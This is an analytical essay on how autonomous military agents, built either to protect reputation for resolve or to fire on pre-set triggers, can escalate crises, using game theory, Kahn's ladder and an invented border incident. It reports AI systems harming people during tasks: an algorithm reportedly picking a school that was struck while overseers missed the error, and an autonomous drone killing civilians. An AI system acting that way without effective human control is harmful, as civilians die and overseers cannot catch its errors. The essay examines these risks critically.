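# Crisis escalation by autonomous agents that follow reputation or pre-set criteria

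## Crises, escalation and two kinds of automated decision

Armed forces now leave some decisions to machines, and a machine can push a dispute towards war without malfunctioning. Whether it does so depends partly on how it is designed. Its builders may design it to protect its side's reputation for resolve, or to carry out a fixed response whenever it detects a fixed condition. A side's reputation for resolve is what others infer from its past behaviour about the losses or risk it will accept rather than give way.

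An invented incident shows the difference. Eleven soldiers from Arland get lost at night, cross a bridge and walk 300 metres into Borland. Suppose Borland guards the border with a system that scores its options by their effect on the country's reputation. It can do nothing, radio a warning, send a drone to hover overhead or fire warning shots. Borland let a similar crossing pass last month, and the system predicts that Arland's generals will think Borland weak if it responds quietly again. Warning shots get the highest score, so the system fires them. Now suppose the system instead follows a rule to shell the bridge behind any armed group that stays more than 200 metres inside the border for over ten minutes. The soldiers stay longer than that, so the system shells the bridge. In both cases, the system did what its builders asked, and Arland's commanders have soldiers in trouble abroad and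 perhaps an hour to respond.

### Crisis, deterrence and escalation

That hour is a crisis, meaning a confrontation in which at least one side sees a raised chance of war and has limited time to decide. Threats in a crisis are meant either to deter or to compel. Deterrence means persuading an opponent that the costs or risks of an action outweigh its benefits, as when Borland shells the bridge to discourage the next patrol. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) takes this definition from the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke. Compellence means using threats to make an opponent do something it is not already doing, as when Borland keeps shelling until Arland gives up a disputed valley. Sacks, a US Marine Corps reservist, notes that American military leaders keep the two apart while Chinese scholars tend to merge them, which leaves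 room for each side to misread the other's threats.

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph from RAND, an American research institute, defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. Perception is the most important part of this definition. Much additional violence does not count as escalation, while some acts count even though the side that carried them out considered them unimportant. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target because they suited the task. Nobody had used cruise missiles in that conflict before, and Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation.

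This was inadvertent escalation, which comes from a deliberate act that the actor did not expect the other side to see as escalatory. In deliberate escalation, the more familiar kind, a state may raise the violence to gain a military advantage or to send a message. Germany sought a military advantage through unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, but this brought in the United States sooner than Germany had expected. Almost everything a system scored on reputation does serves as a message. Accidental escalation comes from an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a crew bombing the wrong target or straying over a boundary.

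The MIT Center for International Studies points out that few wars have begun without policymakers authorising them. This is a fair reason to be cautious about claims that the last two kinds could start a war by accident. But the record comes from crises in which people could still refuse the next order, so it is weaker evidence about a system that received its orders months earlier.

### Kahn's ladder

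The best-known picture of escalation is a ladder. Herman Kahn, in *On Escalation* (1965), an American strategist's guide to how a dispute might grow into nuclear war, gave it 44 rungs. He had published a version with 16 steps in 1962. Prospect magazine credits the later book's confidence to the Cuban missile crisis of that year, which suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step. The rungs fall into seven groups, with a named threshold between each group and the next, as Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Managing Crises in the Information Age* (2022) sets out:

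| Rungs | Group | Example | Threshold above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis manoeuvring | Solemn and formal declarations | Don't rock the boat |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Show of force | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Large conventional war | No nuclear use |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | Local nuclear war | Central sanctuary |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | Demonstration attack on the enemy's interior | Central war |
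| 32–38 | Military central wars | Attacks on the enemy's forces | City targeting |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | "Spasm or insensate war" | None |

"Central sanctuary" is the understanding that the main rivals' homelands stay off limits. Kahn put "barely nuclear war" at rung 15, well below the "no nuclear use" threshold, because he meant an accidental or unauthorised detonation that both sides might still treat as an exception.

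On Kahn's ladder, people make decisions at every rung before climbing further, and they can also climb down. He thought nations were more likely to reach annihilation by choice than by accident. *Dangerous Thresholds* objects that "you cannot fall up a ladder". Climbing takes effort, whereas escalation can happen unintentionally and is usually easier than de-escalation. The monograph instead compares escalation to crossing a treacherous mountainside with the worst outcome at the bottom. It also objects that a ladder has only one dimension, whereas a war can grow more intense (vertical escalation) or spread to new places (horizontal escalation), and the two sides may not agree on which of two dissimilar steps is worse.

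Kahn warned readers against using the ladder as a template for every crisis. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review compared it with the first eight months of the 2022 war in Ukraine and found that events matched fairly well, though some rungs came late or not at all. For automated systems, the ladder's most useful feature is its assumption that somebody makes a fresh choice at each rung. The two designs in the border incident differ in where that choice is made.

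### Two designs, and how to tell them apart

For each available action *a*, a reputation-seeking agent estimates *R(a)*, the resolve that rivals and allies will attribute to its side after seeing *a*, and takes the action with the highest expected *R(a)*. In its pure form, the agent considers nothing else, so casualties and lost ground matter only if they change what others believe about that resolve. A real system would presumably have other objectives too, and would behave more like the pure form as the weight on reputation grew. Human leaders can develop a similar goal during a crisis, whereas the agent has it before the crisis begins. HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, observes that once a crisis has started "not losing becomes a goal in itself", even where the original stakes were small.

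A rule-following agent takes a set action when it detects a particular condition, which is its pre-set criterion. It does not estimate at that moment what the action will lead to. Sacks describes a clear case, a naval blockade of unmanned weapons programmed to engage any foreign vessel or aircraft that comes within a set distance.

The two systems could respond differently if the border incident changed slightly. If Arland's patrol had stopped after 190 metres, the rule-following system would have done nothing, but the reputation-seeking system might still have fired. If nobody could ever have learned of the crossing, the reputation-seeking system would have had no reason to shoot, but the rule-following system would still have shelled the bridge.

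Builders can also combine the two kinds of decision. In one hybrid, a rule determines when Borland responds and a reputation score determines how hard. Ten minutes after the crossing, control passes to a program that picks the response most likely to impress Arland. Conversely, a reputation-seeking agent might choose to install a rule because of how the choice looks. Sacks suggests that a state could show determination by openly switching a weapon to autonomous operation, so that whether it fires depends on a pre-programmed red line rather than on a person's decision.

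An autonomous system can escalate a crisis by accident without malfunctioning, that is, without departing from what its builders specified. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) imagines American weapons in South Korea with instructions to strike the North if enough North Korean troops cross the Demilitarized Zone. Leys worries that a computer glitch or a large military exercise could set them off. The glitch would be a malfunction, but if an exercise met the criterion as written, the weapons would be doing what their code required. The resulting strike would still be accidental escalation, since nobody in authority meant to start a war over an exercise. Testing the system against its specification won't reveal the problem if the fault lies in the specification.

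The side under fire may be unable to tell these cases apart. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that adversaries may read a machine's error as a deliberate attack, especially when tension is high.

### Automated, autonomous and advisory systems

The Forge also separates automated from autonomous systems, following the scholar Heather Roff. Automated systems carry out pre-programmed, repeatable tasks without learning or adapting, while autonomous systems can select targets, learn and adapt. The terms mark the ends of a spectrum and don't correspond exactly to the two designs. Borland's rule needs little more than a range-finder and a clock, but its builders could replace the range-finder with a machine-learning model that judges whether a group is "hostile". That would make the detection more sophisticated while keeping the same fixed response. A reputation-seeking agent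 needs some model of what other people will think, so it will normally be closer to the autonomous end.

Who carries out the decision is a separate question. Leys reports a common division into weapons with a human "in the loop", who selects and engages each target; "on the loop", who can override the machine; and "out of the loop". He also cites an objection from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that these labels describe a whole machine, although control varies by task and can change during a mission. For example, a drone may navigate alone but need permission to fire.

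Either design can also be limited to giving advice. A reputation-seeking adviser would rank Borland's options and leave a colonel to pick one. This is safer to the extent that the colonel has time, other information and a willingness to disagree. The Forge cites evidence that operators tend to trust automated systems too much and become less ready to step in. If the colonel approves whatever option the system ranks first, there is little practical difference between letting it advise and letting it act.

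### The game of chicken

Georgetown Security Studies Review compares Kahn's view of escalation to chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Let Borland and Arland each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to stand firm or to yield. Borland's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Arland stands firm | Arland yields |
|---|---|---|
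| **Borland stands firm** | −10, −10 | +1, 0 |
| **Borland yields** | 0, +1 | 0, 0 |

The numbers are illustrative. They describe a small prize and a disaster ten times as large.

Borland should yield if it expects Arland to stand firm, since 0 beats −10, and stand firm if it expects Arland to yield, since +1 beats 0. If Arland stands firm with probability *p*, standing firm is worth an average of (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*, to Borland, and yielding is worth 0. Borland should therefore stand firm only when *p* is below 1/11, about 9 percent.

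The game has two stable outcomes in which each side makes a definite choice. In both, one side stands firm and the other yields, but the payoffs don't determine which side does which. In a third equilibrium, both sides randomise, each standing firm with probability 1/11. Disaster then has a probability of 1/121, a little under 1 percent, and neither side gains anything on average from taking the risk.

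In this game, yielding means giving up some or all of the thing in dispute. A side in a real crisis can also step down, lowering the level of violence while keeping its claim, but the game doesn't include that option. It also has no penalty for looking weak, since a side that yields gets 0 whether or not the other side yields. A reputation-seeking objective adds such a penalty, which makes yielding worth less to the agent. A rule whose condition has been met removes the option of yielding altogether.

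### What militaries automate in 2026

Much of the publicly known military AI gives advice. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a study of command and control, describes machine learning that finds patterns quickly and suggests courses of action. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (February 2026) reported that the US military had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, during the January raid on Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. In the Iran war, American and Israeli forces have used AI to identify and select targets, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026).

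The same war shows that a human check may add little. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that AI greatly shortened the time US forces needed for targeting, and that the February 28 strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. According to War on the Rocks, an algorithm reportedly picked the school that US forces struck, allegedly from out-of-date data, and the people overseeing it missed the error.

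Some systems fire without waiting for human approval. The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships can engage incoming missiles automatically, because a crew member's approval might come too late. It is a rule-following agent with a narrow condition and a defensive response. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. Britain plans to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. There seems to be no public record of any state fielding a weapon whose stated objective is its side's reputation. Such a design remains possible, and systems that advise may tend toward that objective.

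No state is known to have given a machine sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and the evidence for this is decent but indirect. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who has run simulated nuclear crises between language models, told Axios that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," though this is one researcher's judgement. In the United States, according to Agahi, early-warning systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, while human operators interpret the data and assess the threat. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) recounts that the United States and China agreed in 2024 on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. India told a UN disarmament debate in October 2026 that humans should make that decision, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop"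 AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

States keep their launch procedures secret, and declarations of this kind don't let outsiders inspect them. The caution is reasonable because the Soviet Union came close to automatic retaliation with its Perimeter system. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) treats human launch authority as a broad political commitment that governments have yet to turn into working safeguards.

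## Reputation for resolve as a goal

When Borland's reputation-seeking system fired warning shots at the lost patrol, it raised the risk of war to strengthen Borland's reputation for resolve among Arland's generals. Game theorists have worked out when this tradeoff makes sense. It depends mostly on how many more disputes Borland expects to have, and with whom.

### Reputation, credibility, status and honour

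A state can have reputations for many things besides resolve. *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014), a review of the research, lists greed and repaying debt among them. A reputation for resolve covers only a certain class of disputes, so a country that fights for every metre of its border may have no reputation for defending its allies.

Credibility is narrower than reputation, because it is the probability that others assign to one particular threat or promise. Borland could have a poor reputation for resolve and still make a credible threat to defend its capital, since everyone can see how much the capital matters to it. Status is a position in a ranking that determines how much deference a state can expect. Dafoe and his co-authors point out that a state can set out to build a reputation, but other states have to grant it status. Honour usually includes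 a willingness to use force in defence and retaliation, the keeping of commitments, and a concern to be seen as honourable. Unlike Borland's system, a commander might retaliate for honour's sake even if nobody would ever hear of it.

Audience costs are the penalties that a leader's own public or political allies impose for backing down, whereas a reputation for resolve consists of beliefs held by rivals and allies abroad. The two are connected, since voters may punish a retreat because they think it makes the country look weak.

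Scholars agree that leaders care about reputation, sometimes obsessively, but disagree about whether they want it for its benefits or for its own sake. Dafoe and colleagues think this argument is largely futile because the two motives are so entangled. A leader who would retaliate out of wounded pride, whatever the consequences, makes a more believable threat than one who would weigh them first, so pride can be useful. The builders of a machine have to choose which motive to build in. In the pure design, they make reputation an end in itself, whatever benefits they hoped it would bring.

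### Why it can pay to fight early

The standard model began as a puzzle by the game theorist Reinhard Selten, in which a chain store faces potential competitors in one market after another. Each time a competitor enters, the store must either start a costly price war or share the market.

In this version of the game, Borland takes the store's place, and each of its twenty neighbours gets one chance to seize a valley. A neighbour that stays at home gets 0. One that invades gets *b*, a number between 0 and 1, if Borland gives way, and *b* − 1 if Borland fights. Borland gets −1 if it fights, 0 if it gives way, and more than 1 if the neighbour stays at home.

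Selten showed that if everyone knows everyone's payoffs, Borland can't frighten off later neighbours by fighting the first few, though that seems the obvious strategy. When the twentieth neighbour arrives, Borland has no later neighbours to deter, so it will give way, and the twentieth neighbour comes in knowing this. Fighting the nineteenth therefore can't deter the twentieth, so Borland gives way to the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier neighbour, back to the first.

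Kreps and Wilson (1982) proved in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that a little doubt is enough to make the obvious strategy work. Suppose the neighbours think there is a small chance, *q*, that Borland prefers fighting to giving way. In equilibrium, a neighbour stays at home if *q* is above *b*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of encounters left, including its own. Since *b* is less than 1, *b*ⁿ shrinks quickly as *n* grows, so even a tiny *q* deters neighbours early in the series.

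Kreps and Wilson work through a case with *b* = 1/2 and a starting *q* of 1/10. The fourth neighbour from the end stays at home because 1/10 is more than (1/2)⁴, or 1/16, but the third from the end comes in because 1/10 is less than (1/2)³, or 1/8. With twenty neighbours, the first seventeen therefore stay at home. When the eighteenth comes in, an ordinary Borland (one that dislikes fighting) fights with probability 1/3. Including the chance that Borland is the other kind, the total chance of a fight is 40 percent. If the twentieth comes in, an ordinary Borland always gives way.

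An ordinary Borland would fight in the early rounds because the neighbours would take a single concession as proof that it dislikes fighting. *q* would then drop to zero and all the remaining neighbours would come in. The loss of 1 from a fight is small compared with that.

In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) get the same pattern from a different kind of uncertainty. Their store definitely loses by fighting, but its competitors think it might be following a simple behavioural rule, such as always fighting. Even a very small suspicion can deter them. Milgrom and Roberts also show that a reputation is worth more, and justifies higher costs, the more often its owner will be able to use it.

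The ordinary Borland imitates a fighter while it has a future to protect, and stops near the end. A reputation-seeking agent loses points by conceding, so it would fight the twentieth neighbour as readily as the first, like the real fighter the neighbours were worried about. That isn't necessarily bad, because if all twenty neighbours know what they are dealing with, they stay at home and there is no fighting. This is the best argument for building such an agent, and it's a decent one, but it holds only if the neighbours understand the agent correctly and have no reputation of their own at stake.

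### When both sides have a reputation to protect

Kreps and Wilson's other model drops the second of those conditions, so each side is unsure about the other. In the resulting game of chicken, each side keeps fighting in the hope of outlasting the other, even when both are virtually certain to be worse off in the short run.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) applies the idea to bargaining. Each side makes a demand, and each has some chance of being an obstinate type that will never accept less. A flexible bargainer then has a reason to pretend to be obstinate. Levin's (2006) lecture notes on the model, also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, compare the result to a war of attrition, in which each side takes losses while waiting for the other to quit.

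In a hypothetical example, Borland and Arland each demand 60 percent of a valley, and each month of delay reduces the value of a settlement to each side by 10 percent. A side that gives in now gets 40 percent. Waiting another month loses it 4 points but gains it 20 if the other side gives in, so waiting breaks even when the other side has a 20 percent chance of giving in that month. In equilibrium, each side has about that chance of giving in each month, which leaves the other indifferent between giving in and waiting.

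Each month without a concession makes both sides look more obstinate. If each side starts with a 10 percent chance of being obstinate, the other side's estimate of that chance passes 30 percent after about six months and reaches 100 percent after eleven and a half, because any flexible side has given in by then. There is a 1 percent chance that both sides are obstinate, in which case neither ever gives in.

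Abreu and Gul show that the equilibrium is unique and involves delay, which wastes part of what the sides are bargaining over. In their general model, delay and waste disappear as the chance of meeting an obstinate type goes to zero. Automation could raise that chance. If Borland fields agents built never to give way, Arland has more reason to think it has met one, and Borland's flexible negotiators have more reason to pose as one. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, introduced obstinate types into laboratory bargaining experiments and found that the other subjects mimicked them.

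*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance. At any point either leader can go to war, give in or keep escalating, and the audience costs of giving in grow with the length of the public standoff. Backing down on the first day may do a leader almost no harm, but after three weeks of speeches it may lose him an election. A leader who keeps going as these costs rise reveals something about how much he cares about the dispute, so his opponent may learn in time that the threat is real. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down.

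The evidence for audience costs is mixed. Michael Tomz found in survey experiments that the public reacts to retreats roughly as the theory expects. But Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, note that his results fit badly with the idea that leaders raise audience costs step by step. Tomz found that these costs were higher when a leader backed down after fighting had begun, but he found no sign that a show of force beforehand raised them. Historians and political scientists who studied real crises were more sceptical. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found that leaders rarely make clear threats, because they think it unwise, and that publics care more about the policy and the country's honour than about whether a leader kept his word. Marc Trachtenberg found no major role for audience costs in any of the crises he examined.

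Leaders must answer to voters for what their autonomous systems do. If Tomz is right that fighting is what makes retreat politically damaging, a Borland system that killed one of the lost soldiers could raise the audience costs for Borland's president before the president knew there was a crisis.

### Putting a price on yielding

In the chicken game between Borland and Arland, a side that yielded got 0 whether or not its rival stood firm. Adding a concern for reputation changes the payoff for yielding to a firm rival from 0 to −*R*. For a reputation-seeking agent, *R* is the drop in its score when it yields in this way, converted into the same units as the other payoffs. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* estimates a model of escalation from data and includes almost the same penalty, an audience cost, which is the utility a country loses when it backs down before its opponent.

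If the rival stands firm with probability *p*, standing firm is still worth 1 − 11*p* on average, while yielding is now worth −*Rp*. Standing firm is better when

1 − 11*p* > −*Rp*, that is, when *p* < 1/(11 − *R*).

The table gives this threshold, along with the chance of war in the equilibrium where both sides randomise.

| *R* | Stand firm if chance of a firm rival is below | Chance of war if both sides carry *R* | Chance of war if only Borland carries *R* |
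|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| 9 | 50% | 25% | 4.5% |

At *R* = 10, yielding is never better than standing firm, because it is as bad as the disaster if the rival is firm and forfeits the prize if the rival isn't.

The threshold is fairly solid, because it only describes what an agent does given its estimate of the rival. The war figures are much less reliable. When both sides randomise, each side's chance of standing firm has to leave the *other* side indifferent between its options. So if only Borland carries *R*, Borland still stands firm 1 time in 11, but Arland becomes firmer even though its payoffs haven't changed. It stands firm 1 time in 6 when *R* is 5, and 1 time in 2 when *R* is 9.

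It's hard to believe that a real Arland would behave like this, since most governments would presumably become more careful when facing a rival that hates to yield. The same game has another equilibrium in which Borland is certain to stand firm, Arland yields and there is no war. If Borland's *R* is above 10 and Arland knows it, this is the only equilibrium. But if both sides have an *R* above 10, both stand firm whatever they expect the other to do, and each loses 10 over a prize worth 1.

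Fearon's growing audience costs amount to an *R* that rises with time. Suppose *R* rises by 1 each day while the value of the valley stays the same. Borland at first backs off if there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is firm, but after ten days it won't back off even if it is certain the rival is firm.

### Do rivals keep score?

All these models assume that others infer resolve from past behaviour. The same assumption underlies arguments about why the United States kept fighting in Vietnam, or what it lost in 2013 by not enforcing its red line in Syria. Several political scientists think this assumption is mostly wrong.

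Jonathan Mercer (1996) argues that leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to circumstances and its firmness to character. On this view, adversaries rarely get a reputation for weakness, however often they retreat. Daryl Press (2005) examined records of past crises, including those of the 1930s, to see whether leaders judged an adversary's threats by whether it had carried out earlier ones. He found almost no evidence that they did, and found that they relied on the military balance and how much the adversary had at stake. If Mercer and Press are right, Borland's system has been making sacrifices to avoid a reputation for weakness that Arland's generals were never going to give it.

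Dafoe and colleagues advise caution about these findings, partly because people tend to leave unsaid what everyone in the room already knows, so meeting minutes may rarely mention a rival's reputation even when it mattered. Selection bias is a bigger problem. Leaders who fear for their reputation avoid backing down where it would hurt them most, so the retreats that historians can study are disproportionately those that did little damage to a leader's reputation.

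In *What American Credibility Myth?*, a War on the Rocks article for general readers, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue that people who doubt that reputation matters have looked for its effects at the wrong moment. By the time a crisis starts, leaders have already used a rival's past behavior to judge how much it cares about what is at stake. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not use force. Someone who read only the records from after the invasion would find Argentine officials saying that Britain didn't value the islands enough, but not why they believed it.

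Their 2015 study therefore looks at which countries get challenged in the first place, using 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001. A country acquires a bad reputation if it yields in a dispute without using force, and this reputation fades by a tenth each year. Allowing for relative power, distance, alliances and how many disputes a country gets into, a country that had yielded the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that hadn't yielded for ten years. Challenges from countries with no part in the original dispute rose by less, about 60 percent. The effect was largest in territorial disputes, where yielding made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely. Yielding over other matters had no clear effect on territorial challenges.

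These are correlations, and a country may yield because of a weakness that the power index misses but its rivals can see. The result holds when each pair of countries is compared only with itself over time, which rules out any weakness that never changes. For automated agents, the coding of outcomes matters more. A country gets a bad mark only for yielding outright, while compromise and stalemate are set aside as ambiguous. The study therefore supports avoiding capitulation, but it gives no reason to think that Borland would lose anything by settling halfway or by de-escalating while keeping its claim.

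*When the world's at stake*, a sceptic's reply in War on the Rocks, grants that a state's record probably influences potential adversaries but denies that the United States must therefore intervene in one country to coerce another. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results partly support this view, since the effects of reputation are weaker among onlookers and seem not to carry over well from one kind of dispute to another.

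Whether *caring* about reputation changes behaviour is a separate question, and it may be the more relevant one for a reputation-seeking agent. *Honor and War* (Dafoe and Caughey, 2016) addresses it by comparing US presidents from the South with the rest. Psychologists and historians have long described the American South as a culture of honour, which teaches people to guard a reputation for resolve. According to ScienceBlog's *U.S. presidents from the South more likely to use force*, the study covered 36 presidents, 11 of them Southern, and 215 disputes between the United States and another country from 1816 to 2010. Under Southern presidents, disputes were twice as likely to involve the use of force, lasted twice as long on average and were three times as likely to end in an American victory.

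Chicago Policy Review's *Lyndon B. Johnson and John F. Kennedy* points out that it is hard to generalise from only eleven Southern presidents. Presidents also weren't assigned to regions at random, although Dafoe and Caughey checked other features of Southern presidencies and found none that seemed able to explain the pattern. Comparing Southern presidents with others is still about the closest thing available to an experiment that increases a decision-maker's concern for reputation. The Southern presidents' extra victories count in favour of caring about reputation, but they don't settle whether the gains were worth the additional force and time. An agent that values only its reputation can't weigh those gains against the force and time used to win them.

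### How a reputation score can overpay

A few made-up numbers give a rough idea of how large *R* should be. Suppose Borland faces a 2 percent chance of a challenge each year, and each challenge lowers its payoff by 3 on the scale of the chicken game. After a capitulation, that chance doubles, and the effect fades evenly over ten years. Borland should then expect 0.11 extra challenges over the decade, for a total loss of 0.33. An *R* of 0.33 barely changes its behaviour, moving the threshold from 9.1 to 9.4 percent.

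The fifteenfold figure for territory gives a very different answer: applying it to the same 2 percent, which is a generous reading, makes *R* about 4.6 and the threshold about 16 percent. If Borland will never have another dispute with anybody, *R* should be zero, because, as Milgrom and Roberts argue, a reputation's value depends on how its owner can still use it.

A fixed score leaves this out. Suppose the builders set *R* at 9 and the agent puts the chance of a firm Arland at 40 percent. Standing firm loses 3.4 on average and yielding loses 3.6 by the agent's score, so the agent stands firm. But if the true *R* in this dispute is 0.33, yielding would have lost only about 0.13. By taking a 40 percent chance of disaster, the agent has accepted an average loss more than twenty times as large.

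Builders could avoid this by re-estimating *R* for each dispute, but they would have trouble measuring it because they can't observe what Arland's generals believe. They would have to use a proxy, such as the tone of official statements or another model's prediction of how the generals will react. These proxies can change within hours of warning shots, but they can't register the absence of a challenge six years later, which is what Borland wanted.

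An agent scored only on its own side's resolve may also miss the harm that firmness does, because its score doesn't count the resolve it provokes in the other side. In studies of deterrence, Paul Huth and his colleagues often found that bullying in one crisis made things worse in the next, much as giving in did. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang used survey experiments and found strong evidence of provocation, where a hostile act makes its target more determined. They also found suggestive evidence that honour, vengeance and reputation lie behind this effect.

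Someone who favours the design could answer that all this describes a badly specified agent. A well-specified one would value resolve by its future use and care about other reputations as well. Research supports this reply. Dafoe and colleagues note that a reputation for restraint in victory, or for mercy towards those who give up quickly, makes conceding more attractive to an opponent. Arland's lost patrol would be more likely to give up if soldiers who surrendered to Borland usually got home unharmed.

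A reputation for keeping one's word may be even more valuable than a reputation for resolve. It lets a state create a new commitment just by announcing it, and it covers promises as well as threats. With such a reputation, Borland could radio that it will hold its fire for twelve hours while the patrol withdraws, and Arland could believe it. Some broken promises damage this reputation more than others. LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, argue that a past alliance violation is informative only when it helps separate reliable partners from unreliable ones. By the same logic, a retreat that any sensible government would have made should reveal little about resolve, and a good agent would count it as only a small loss of reputation.

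So the reply succeeds against the pure design, but it leaves the builders with a harder job. Restraint is hard to score because it consists largely of things that didn't happen. The two reputations also conflict in the cases that matter. Holding fire at the bridge makes Borland look restrained and perhaps weak, and firing does the opposite, so the builders would have needed to decide, before the soldiers got lost, how much weight to give each reputation.

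## Pre-set criteria as commitments

The builders of Borland's rule-following system decided months in advance when it would shell the bridge, so that nobody could waver on the night. This makes the rule a commitment, a step by which one side removes its own later options, or makes them less attractive, to change what the other side does.

A commitment can take the place of a reputation. In Selten's game, Borland had no way to deter the twentieth neighbour. Suppose that before the first neighbour moved, Borland had installed a machine that fights every invader. If the neighbours knew about the machine and believed it would fight, none of the twenty would invade, and Borland wouldn't have to fight anyone to convince them.

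### The parts of a rule

A pre-set criterion has five parts. The trigger is the event its builders want to respond to, and the sensor is whatever detects that event. The response is the action that follows. Authority is the power to carry out the response, held by a person or a machine. Cancellation covers who can stop the response, how, and until when.

Much of the danger comes from the difference between the event an agent is meant to respond to and what its sensor measures. Borland's builders wanted to respond to incursions, but a range-finder measures distance, so it gives the same reading for an invader as for a lost soldier.

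Some better-known arrangements combine the same parts differently. A tripwire is a small force stationed where an attacker would have to hit it, so that its losses draw its government into the war. A red line is a leader's warning that a particular act will bring a response. Standing rules of engagement specify in advance when soldiers may open fire. A doomsday machine retaliates automatically, and nobody can call it off.

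| | Trigger | Sensor | Response | Authority | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripwire | Attack on the stationed force | The force itself | Wider war, extent left open | Government | Government can decline to fight |
| Red line | A named act, often loosely defined | Intelligence agencies | Often unstated | Leader | Leader can back down |
| Rules of engagement | Hostile act or intent | Soldier on the spot | Force up to a set limit | Soldier or commander | Superiors can change the rules |
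| Borland's rule | Incursion | Range-finder and clock | Shelling the bridge | Machine | None |
| Doomsday machine | Nuclear attack | Instruments | Nuclear retaliation | Machine | None |

Tripwires, red lines and rules of engagement all leave someone to decide whether to respond. A leader can still abandon a red line, though doing so may incur audience costs. Borland's rule is like a doomsday machine in that the response is automatic, but the response is much less destructive.

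### Schelling's case for giving up control

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic argument for making a binding commitment. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car wins, because only the other driver can now prevent the crash. In the game between Borland and Arland, a binding commitment by Borland deletes the row in which Borland yields. Arland then gets 0 if it yields and −10 if it doesn't, so it yields.

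*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) applies this to nuclear weapons. A threat to use them against a country that can retaliate in kind is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. That danger doesn't affect a launch program's output unless its programmers include it in the criteria. States can also make such threats more believable by putting missiles on hair-trigger alert or giving officers authority to launch. Automation goes further by removing the human decision to launch, which those measures still require.

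Schelling's argument needs five things to be true of the rival:

1. It knows about the rule.
2. It believes that the rule will run.
3. It can tell what would trigger it.
4. It has time to comply.
5. It hasn't committed itself first.

The rule never has to run if all five conditions hold, but if any one fails, Borland may end up carrying out a response it hoped never to use. If each condition has a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold is only 59 percent.

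The easiest condition to meet is that the adversary knows the rule, but armed forces have good reasons to keep their rules secret. If Arland learned that Borland responds only to patrols that go more than 200 metres in and stay for ten minutes, it could send patrols 190 metres in every night, or 300 metres in for nine minutes. Borland could reply by announcing a stricter limit than the one it enforces, say 100 metres. Anybody who respected the announced limit would be safe. But Arland might discover by probing that Borland doesn't enforce the 100-metre limit, and then wonder whether Borland was bluffing about other things too.

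It is harder to make a rival believe that a threat is automated. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that if automation makes threats more effective, states have a reason to claim it falsely and get the benefit without the danger. Leaders are also known to dislike giving up control, and a state is unlikely to prove its claim by showing an enemy its source code, because the enemy might find a weakness in it. But they argue that a rival doesn't need to be certain. A public test, a leader's statement or intercepted messages could make the claim seem likely enough to matter. So could the circumstances, since a leader who is losing a war might really take the risk.

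The rival also has to know which acts to avoid. This is simple when the trigger is crossing a line on a map, but much harder when a machine-learning model classifies groups as "hostile", because even the model's builders may not be able to say what would set it off. Borland could restrict itself to triggers that anyone can measure, such as distance and time. Its rival would then have a clearer idea of what to avoid, but Borland would make more mistakes, because distance and time are not enough to distinguish a lost patrol from an invasion.

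Even a rival that understands the rule may not be able to obey it in time. Arland's soldiers didn't know they were in Borland, and their commanders first heard about the crossing when the shells landed. Deterrence works on people who are making a choice, and nobody in Arland had chosen to cross the border. A siren and a longer delay would fix much of this at the border, where Borland loses little by waiting an hour, but an hour's delay against incoming missiles could defeat the purpose of the rule.

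If Arland has already made it impossible for itself to back down, Borland would only guarantee a conflict by doing the same. Borland can check for this before it commits, but Arland may commit while Borland is checking.

### Leaving something to chance

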